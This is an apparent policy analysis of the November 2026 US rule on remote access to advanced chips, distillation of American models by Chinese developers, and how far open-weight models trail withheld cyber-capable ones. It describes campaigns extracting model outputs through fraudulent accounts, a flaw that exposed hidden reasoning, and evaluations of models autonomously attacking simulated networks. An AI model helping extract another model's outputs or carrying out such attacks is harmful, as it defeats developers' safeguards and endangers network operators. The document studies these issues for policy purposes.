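The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. According to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips remotely to train advanced models. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

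BIS attached a condition to the hardware rather than banning renting. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are destined for a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP, the speed measure that export rules already use. BIS decides on applications case by case.

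BIS also requires a licence if an operator that lawfully imported its chips later wants to rent a large block of them to a Chinese developer. It treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips don't move. The requirement applies in every foreign country, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for data centres run by American companies.

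Operators cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting capacity between sites, because they must add up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work and data as one system. They must also consider their customers' customers. A Singapore firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as providing compute for that company. If an operator cannot or will not tell its chip supplier enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use.

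Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers buyers there more likely than normal to divert chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

There are two main exemptions. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Operators can also provide any amount of compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, provided the system does nothing else. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

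Data centres that already served covered companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that applying by then is not enough.

The same document formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and would have controlled exports of some model weights. Its replacement leaves most destinations open but restricts who may use the chips once they arrive. The new threshold is also stricter for small orders. According to WilmerHale, the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice 12 million TPP in such an order without a licence.

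### What 12 million TPP can train

Since TPP is trillions of operations a second times bit length, dividing the threshold by 16 gives its speed on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

That is the full speed of about 750 H100s, a comparison that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, these 750 would deliver 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and complete about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. They would reach the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for DeepSeek-R1 in about 154 days, or in half that time if the developer trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation.

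A developer can therefore train a model of R1's size without anyone needing a licence. The licensing threshold limits the speed of computation but not the total, so a developer can do larger training runs by taking longer. In a full year, the same chips would complete about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold for heavier duties. A training run as large as the one estimated for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take seven years.

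Those times assume the original developers' methods. R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and the compute needed to match them has presumably fallen since. The table shows how many days a developer exactly at the threshold would need if the required compute falls by a factor of three or ten each year.

| Model to match | Yearly fall in required compute | With the original methods | November 2026 | November 2027 |
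|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 times | 154 days | 21 days | 7 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 times | 154 days | 2 days | under a day |
| GPT-5 | 3 times | 2,500 days | 620 days | 210 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 times | 2,500 days | 130 days | 13 days |

The figures for GPT-5 are less reliable because the estimate of its training compute is speculative and some efficiency gains may appear only in large runs. They also leave out the experiments a developer runs before the final training run. Still, on the day the threshold took effect, it was probably already too high to keep Chinese developers from reaching R1's capability. It would delay a model like GPT-5 for another year or two at the threefold rate, but would barely delay it at the tenfold rate.

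BIS could lower the threshold, but it could not keep doing so for long. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, BIS would have to cut the threshold ninefold in two years, to about 1.3 million TPP, to keep the training time for that capability constant. Many small operators have that much capacity, which equals 84 H100s or 25 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Even the current threshold equals only about 220 B300s, or just over three of Nvidia's standard racks. As chips get faster, more operators will exceed it and have to check their customers.

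The threshold's relative effect should last longer, because the leaders keep enlarging their training runs, but renting from several operators would weaken it. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without any of them exceeding the threshold. This would work for inference, because separate sites can answer separate requests. Splitting a single training run is harder, because its chips must constantly exchange data, and connecting the sites closely enough might make them count as linked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must add together what it rents to separate Chinese customers. If not, one large data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese start-ups.

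### Objections from industry and host countries

Cloud providers must do much of the compliance work. They have to measure how much computing power covered companies use across linked sites and identify who is behind each customer, but their existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that BIS never defined the "significant volume" of compute that obliges existing operators to get a licence by February. BIS responds that the control is a logical extension of existing ones, because the same companies already need a licence to receive the same chips. That is a good reason to cover renting, but it doesn't resolve how operators should count the compute.

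The legal basis for controlling remote access is also in doubt. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill would extend the government's authority to cover foreign adversaries' use of chips through cloud services. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it has not become law.

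The bill would therefore let the government regulate access directly, whereas BIS has to regulate it through exports and transfers of hardware. This indirect approach is easier to defend for new shipments than for a data centre that changes customers without moving any chips. A court might uphold the control on shipments but reject the control on chips already in place, which would exempt much of the capacity that Chinese companies rent today.

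BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, they may also disagree about how freely to grant licences, and the rule's effect depends heavily on that.

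American partners and allies protested against the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The new rule gives some countries a narrower but stronger grievance. A Malaysian operator now needs a licence for chips that a nearby American-owned competitor can import with a monthly report. The United States justifies this as a way to prevent chips from being diverted. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Malaysia had already moved towards closer supervision. The week before the announcement, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

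### Early signs

Suppliers and customers reacted within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times. Moonshot stepped up its search for computing power in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The 12 million TPP threshold also applies in Europe, so moving there would not by itself avoid the rule.

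The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The person who described Moonshot's plans said that computing capacity in China could not make up the shortfall.

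These reports do not yet show that the rule has slowed anyone down. Zhipu was already close to its release date when the rule took effect, and existing operators had until February to get licences. One of the sources attributed part of the delay to American companies' safeguards against distillation, which have slowed Moonshot too. Moonshot's longer timetable is a forecast that assumes it loses all access, but BIS may grant some licences, and small blocks of chips need none. The sources are also unnamed, and neither company immediately responded to The Business Times.

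Capacity that Chinese companies give up remains available to others. The Indonesian operator that lost Moonshot's business can look for other customers, including Chinese companies that need less than the threshold. Chinese AI as a whole may therefore lose less than Moonshot does.

The better test will come after February 2027. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on renting Nvidia's chips abroad. If the rule works, releases from Moonshot and Alibaba should slow more than those from Zhipu and DeepSeek. Even this comparison will be imperfect, because the safeguards against distillation may affect the companies differently and Huawei's supply may change.

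Chan told VOA that he expects Chinese models to fall further behind leading American ones in the near term, even if the shift to Chinese chips helps China later. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

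## Training on the outputs of stronger models

A company that cannot buy or rent enough chips can still buy answers from a stronger model running on someone else's chips and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and it passes some of the capability of the stronger model (the teacher) to the weaker one (the student). US chip controls do not cover a model's outputs, so distillation is a source of leakage from those controls. It can also evade a separate limit on access. American developers' terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and a company that opens accounts under false pretences to do so is breaking those terms.

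### What passes from teacher to student

In the original method, published in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that customers of the leading commercial models cannot do this, because the services return only text, without the necessary probabilities. Nathan Lambert, the researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes Interconnects, says the modern practice is better described as making synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model.

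The teacher's text is most useful when it includes step-by-step reasoning, which shows how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how a developer can also have the teacher write new exercises, remove errors from existing training data, or grade the student's own attempts.

Developers mostly use the teacher's solutions in supervised fine-tuning, a stage after pre-training in which the student imitates good examples. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the student tries to solve problems itself and a program rewards the attempts that succeed.

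### Why imitation costs less than trial and error

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because a model has to generate many failed attempts to find a few that work. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. On average it generates 10 million tokens before it has one correct solution to learn from. A stronger teacher model that succeeds half the time needs about 20,000. Those tokens also come from the teacher's chips, so the student's developer can use its own chips for something else.

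The leading developers have no stronger model to copy. According to the Hindustan Times, American firms now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer with a weaker model can gain some of the resulting capabilities by training on the outputs of these firms' models, for the price of the queries.

In Alibaba's tests with its own Qwen3 models, a student model that attempted problems and had a teacher model assess its attempts scored 74.4% on AIME, a competition mathematics test. This took about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have taken. A student that only copied finished solutions scored 55.0%. Alibaba owned the teacher, but an outside customer would have to pay for every assessment. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that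 Chinese laboratories could afford to use the strongest American models this way.

A weaker model needs little data to learn to copy a stronger model's finished solutions. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, whereas pre-training uses trillions.

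*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a controlled study of models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, found that distillation was more efficient than ordinary pre-training if the compute used to train the teacher was not counted, as for a company that buys access to somebody else's model. This advantage disappeared at large amounts of compute. The study concerned pre-training, so its results may not carry over to fine-tuning on purchased text.

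### Small students, broad knowledge and long tasks

DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's comparison shows how the results depend on the size of the model being trained. MATH is an easier mathematics test than AIME, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
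| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA, its score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The size gap between the largest student and R1 is wider than the table suggests, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model and the table counts only its active parameters. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities.

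Knowledge of facts is hard to compress. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. Casual users may not notice the difference, since human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. A developer can also choose its queries to the stronger model to suit particular benchmarks, so a distilled model's scores may overstate its general ability.

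Long tasks are also a problem for a student model that has only imitated finished work, because it has had no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Epoch AI and Lambert think that reasoning well across many kinds of task takes large-scale reinforcement learning, for which the student's developer needs its own chips and training environments.

Programming is a partial exception. ChinaTalk notes that when a developer runs Anthropic's Claude on a coding job, each action it takes is visible, such as editing a file or running a test. Tests can then show which jobs succeeded, and a Chinese laboratory can train on those and continue with reinforcement learning.

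### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. He expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its V4 model.

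Anthropic's September report described a much larger operation, in which five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to the Hindustan Times. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Alibaba alone accounted for over 151 million in three months, and ChinaTalk adds that Alibaba's queries concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. If these figures are right, the importance of distillation may vary greatly from one Chinese developer to another.

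The company that reported these counts competes with those it accuses, and outsiders cannot check the counts against the traffic. Other evidence supports the general claim. CNAS notes that OpenAI has also named Chinese entities and that Google has described similar activity without naming anyone. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry.

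Chinese models also measurably resemble American ones, and some occasionally introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Lambert thinks they learned this by imitating text that contains such phrases. These similarities are weaker evidence of a deliberate campaign than they look, because models' reasoning is now all over the internet, as Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says.

Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Moonshot, for example, attributed Kimi K3's performance to a new architecture. Even if that is true, Moonshot could also have collected Claude's outputs.

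In July, by contrast, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its AI division from distilling models made outside the company. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, cites a report that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. It also cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, which paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to overtake anyone.

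### How much of the compute gap it makes up

The most detailed estimate of distillation's effect comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), whose method ChinaTalk summarises. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. (This compares laboratories, which may be why it is higher than Epoch AI's ratio of 7 to 1 between the countries.) IFP calculates that this advantage alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It then uses the few published experiments, including DeepSeek's with R1, to estimate that distillation reduces that lag by about 6.5 months.

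80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The lag predicted from compute is proportional to the logarithm of the leader's advantage, and half of ln(16) is ln(4), so halving the lag is equivalent to cutting the leader's advantage from 16 times to 4 times. Without distillation, a Chinese developer would need four times its present chips to achieve that.

IFP's result assumes that compute is the only important difference between the two sides. It also assumes that experiments with fairly small student models, tested largely on mathematics and science, are a fair guide to how much a company would gain when training a model near the frontier. In the table of Qwen students, the apparent benefit depends heavily on the test, which is a reason for caution.

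Epoch AI observes that Chinese developers lag the US by about six to seven months. ChinaTalk adds the time they gain by following the US, for which it uses IFP's figure of 6.5 months, and concludes that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. Its author suspects the true gain is larger, because following includes more than distillation. A laboratory that waits a few months can buy the same training datasets and environments for far less, and it learns which techniques have worked. Some may also steal secrets. The author thinks the real lag is about two months longer than release dates suggest, since American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

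Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation the gap could almost double. The Hindustan Times, which quotes his estimate, puts the present gap at three to six months and gives no calculation for the doubling. Almost doubling that range would give a gap of just under 6 to 12 months.

These estimates are less independent than they seem. ChinaTalk took its main number from IFP, and IFP's number depends on a compute ratio and a growth rate that are both uncertain. As a rough check, the table shows how much more Chinese developers would have to get from each unit of compute to trail by only seven months, assuming, as before, that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. The tenfold ratio is closer to Epoch AI's description of the gap between leading and "compute-poor" laboratories. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much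 on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together.

| American advantage in compute | Yearly gain from better algorithms | Lag expected from compute alone | Factor needed to explain a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 3 times | 13 months | 3.8 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 11 months | 2.3 |
| 16 times | 10 times | 9 months | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 7.5 months | 1.2 |

IFP's factor of four fits the first row, but the last row leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. Even a correct factor would include the effects of every difference between the two sides except the amount of compute. If worse software or slower chips hold Chinese developers back, for instance, distillation must be helping them more than the table shows.

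Epoch AI avoids this problem by looking at distilled models directly. On MATH, the distilled Qwen models did as well as ordinary models that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On GPQA, they matched models that had used several times more. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold reduction in tokens is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from.

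Saving data or parameters is not the same as saving compute. Epoch AI calls the evidence shoddy, but tentatively concludes that distillation can make compute use several times more efficient across a broad range of abilities, and that this probably isn't enough to make up for having ten times less compute. IFP's factor of four is consistent with that conclusion, though both rely on the same R1 experiments.

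Unlike better algorithms, distillation from the best model helps only developers with weaker models. It also takes time, because a follower has to wait for a release, collect outputs and then train. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long the training run alone could take.

### Doubts from people who train models

Lambert and Millidge accept that distillation is useful but doubt that Chinese progress depends on it. Both point to the growing share of a model's ability that comes from reinforcement learning. At that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, and Claude's outputs cannot replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

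Millidge sees a stronger model's examples as a way to start reinforcement learning, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward and learns nothing. The examples provide some initial success cheaply, but in Millidge's experience getting that success is rarely what holds developers back. They have more trouble building varied training environments that a model cannot cheat. DeepSeek also showed in its original R1 paper that a model could learn to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without examples to imitate, although the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. Millidge expects that if Chinese companies lost access to American models, they would pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies already pay their own experts.

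CNAS thinks the starting point matters more. A model that has imitated better solutions can solve more of the problems it then practises on, so it learns from solving harder problems. Developers can also use those gains to pre-train their next model. On this view, a head start grows over time, and the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning is a poor measure of how much the head start helped.

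In a later post, written after the release of Kimi K3, Lambert raises some practical objections. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers building open models have had trouble updating their recipes to use newer ones. Training on a teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse. He also thinks K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out too early to have benefited from distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. In his view, distillation probably helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of good solutions.

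CNAS argues that so many well-run firms would be unlikely to use distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That shows the benefit justifies the cost, which may be low. Lambert observes that a company with more money than chips has few ways to get more compute, and that buying a model's outputs is one of them. Such a company would have reason to buy them even if the benefit were modest.

A decisive test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question. For example, Chinese models come closer to American ones on software engineering than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because distillation improved their coding skills or because their developers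 prioritized useful work.

ByteDance may be the closest thing to a natural experiment in doing without distillation. Zhang acknowledged that this was causing the company to fall behind, according to the Hindustan Times. His admission is some evidence against Millidge, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm from his own policy. But ByteDance had already barred the distillation of closed models in 2023, so the July decision cannot explain all of its lag.

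A gain of two to four times in effective compute is compatible with Epoch AI's evidence and with most of the table.

 At twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute, that gain is worth between three and seven months.

### Cutting off the supply

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to flag attempts to extract it. In August researchers found a flaw that let Chinese firms see the hidden reasoning, and both companies moved to close it. OpenAI says that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic has also begun to charge for requests that Claude refuses as distillation attempts.

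Anthropic says these measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of about 5% to 7% of its revenue. It doesn't expect the reduction to last without further work. The measures also affect honest customers, who can no longer read the reasoning behind answers they paid for and may be charged for a refusal if a classifier flags their request by mistake.

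Cutting the data by 99% may reduce the benefit by less than that. One percent of 180 million messages is 1.8 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its small models. But those examples contained full reasoning, and messages without it should be worth much less. Hiding the reasoning does more to prevent copying of mathematical ability than of programming ability, because the model's actions stay visible when it programs.

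Developers also see only part of the traffic to their models. When customers reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, their requests go to the provider, which may have promised to keep them private. CNAS adds that legal constraints and privacy rules restrict what American developers can tell one another about suspicious activity. Cutting off access also doesn't undo the spread of capabilities that has already happened. Once one Chinese company has trained a model on Claude's outputs and published the weights, others can distil from that model freely.

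A developer could stop selling general access to its best models. Lambert doubts any leading company will do so soon, because selling access is a basic part of the business. He thinks restricting chip sales would have more effect than trying to police distillation.

### Proposed laws

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies use it routinely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) separates authorised from adversarial distillation, but both use the same technique and differ in whether the stronger model's owner has given permission. A law therefore has to define misuse by who collects the outputs and how they obtained access.

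The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April 2026, would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such campaigns by "entities of concern". The next day, the White House promised in a memorandum to help companies defend themselves. Fudan University in Shanghai links the memorandum to an earlier American plan for a centre where companies could share information about threats. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation and treat it as seriously as breaches of the chip controls. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to the organisations on it.

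IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues for government action because it considers industry's defences necessary but insufficient, and it cites the Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek's models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions. The estimates support some of that caution. A successful crackdown would do as much as a large tightening of export controls if distillation is equivalent to having four times as many chips, but if the multiple is only 1.2, it would cost American companies revenue for a few weeks of extra lead.

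Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against both distillation and the gaps in the chip controls. The lower end is close to what IFP calculates from compute alone. The upper end would also require the compute gap to widen.

Enforcement in China is unlikely. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. In August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, defended the practice as a way to keep AI development open. So American penalties would have to restrict what Chinese companies still want from the US, including chips, customers and access to American models.

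## Withheld models and the open models that catch up

A developer can also keep a capability from spreading by refusing to sell it. In 2026 American developers began to withhold models that were unusually good at breaking into computers, and the US government restricted some models. Each of these limits applies to only one model, so another company can still build a model with the same abilities and publish its weights for anyone to use. A restriction's effect therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

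### The restrictions of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners in critical industries, to give them time to prepare for a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version finished it in six of ten, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

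Anthropic's lead was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to developers on 23 April, 16 days later, and that model also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The public version has safeguards against use in attacks, and from then on these did as much as Anthropic's limits on access to keep the ability from attackers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) thinks it is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview with extra safety training. Later in June a Commerce Department order took Fable 5 offline for about 18 days. The legal position of frontier models was uncertain that summer, which scaling01 attributes to their possible use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An order like this prevents misuse of one model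 while it is in force, but 18 days is short compared with the months open developers take to catch up. The order also takes the model away from people who use it for defence.

GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July. The government approved customers for it, and OpenAI limited its strongest cyber functions to vetted users in a programme called Daybreak. SC Media UK reports that GPT-5.6 surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview had been out for three months by then. In September OpenAI similarly restricted the most powerful cyber features of GPT-6 Astra.

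Developers vet customers to give defenders a capability while denying it to attackers. This stops working once attackers have another model that is good enough. An open-weight model is the most useful to them because nobody can revoke their access.

### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

The most careful measurement of this lag is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well. It concluded that the open models were four to seven months behind. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

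The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded the tasks by the skill they require, from technically minded novice to expert with more than ten years' experience, and gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. Only eight tasks were at expert level, so this result is least certain for expert skills, which matter most. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

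The second part used simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best closed models for cyber tasks even when it was new. The upper figure of seven months thus applies to the better of the two open models.

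AISI gives this second part less weight because it has few simulated networks. The networks have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and says the narrower lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

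Other estimates from 2026 are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated in the spring that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which is towards the top of AISI's range. The two studies use different tests, so the difference is weak evidence that the lag has grown since the summer.

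Open models can fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every d months, and open models are L months behind, the best closed models can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks. With an eight-month lag, the middle of its 2025 range, the best closed models could complete tasks twice as long. By February AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. With a lag of 5.5 months, the best closed models could then complete tasks about 2.3 times as long, so on these figures the difference in ability grew slightly.

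### The lag in general capability

Open models trail by less on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged three months through October 2025. Since January 2026 it has averaged four months, with an average score gap of 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Those two models came out more than eight months apart, which makes four months look short. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gets the shorter figure by allowing for uncertainty in the scores. It recalculates them many times from resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore count as having caught up even when its score is lower, as long as the difference could be chance. If its score had to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

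*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag closed ones, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several of the major open models Raschka examined were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out.

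### Why estimates differ

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, shows how large the effect can be.

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary estimate (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
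| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics (scaling01) | more than 7 months |

The index on which Kimi K3 looks best gives 58% of its weight to coding and agentic tasks, at which the model is strong. Moonshot, its developer, published 35 test results at launch, none of them on cyber, biology or chemistry. These scores are therefore little help in estimating how long a dangerous capability will stay out of reach.

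Developers can also raise a model's score on a public benchmark by building training exercises that closely resemble it, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. *How far behind are open models?* (May 2026) finds that the gap is likely even larger on real tasks than on benchmarks with private questions.

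Models also come out one at a time, so the measured lag varies with the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A study done soon after a strong open release will find a short lag.

Trends based on so few releases are fragile. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to match an era's first leading closed model halved from each era to the next. In the latest era, open models took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. The pattern has only three points, and by the time open models matched each of those closed models, better ones were already out. Dborin extended a similar trend in *Prediction* and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December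 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

For a withheld model, the most important difference between studies is whether they measure the lag backward or forward. Nearly all measure it backward, by finding when closed models were as good as the best open model is now. A defender preparing for Mythos Preview's abilities to spread needs a forward estimate of when open models will be as good as Mythos Preview. The two lags differ if the closed model was a large jump. Mythos Preview did not change Kimi K3's backward lag, because Kimi K3 was far less capable.

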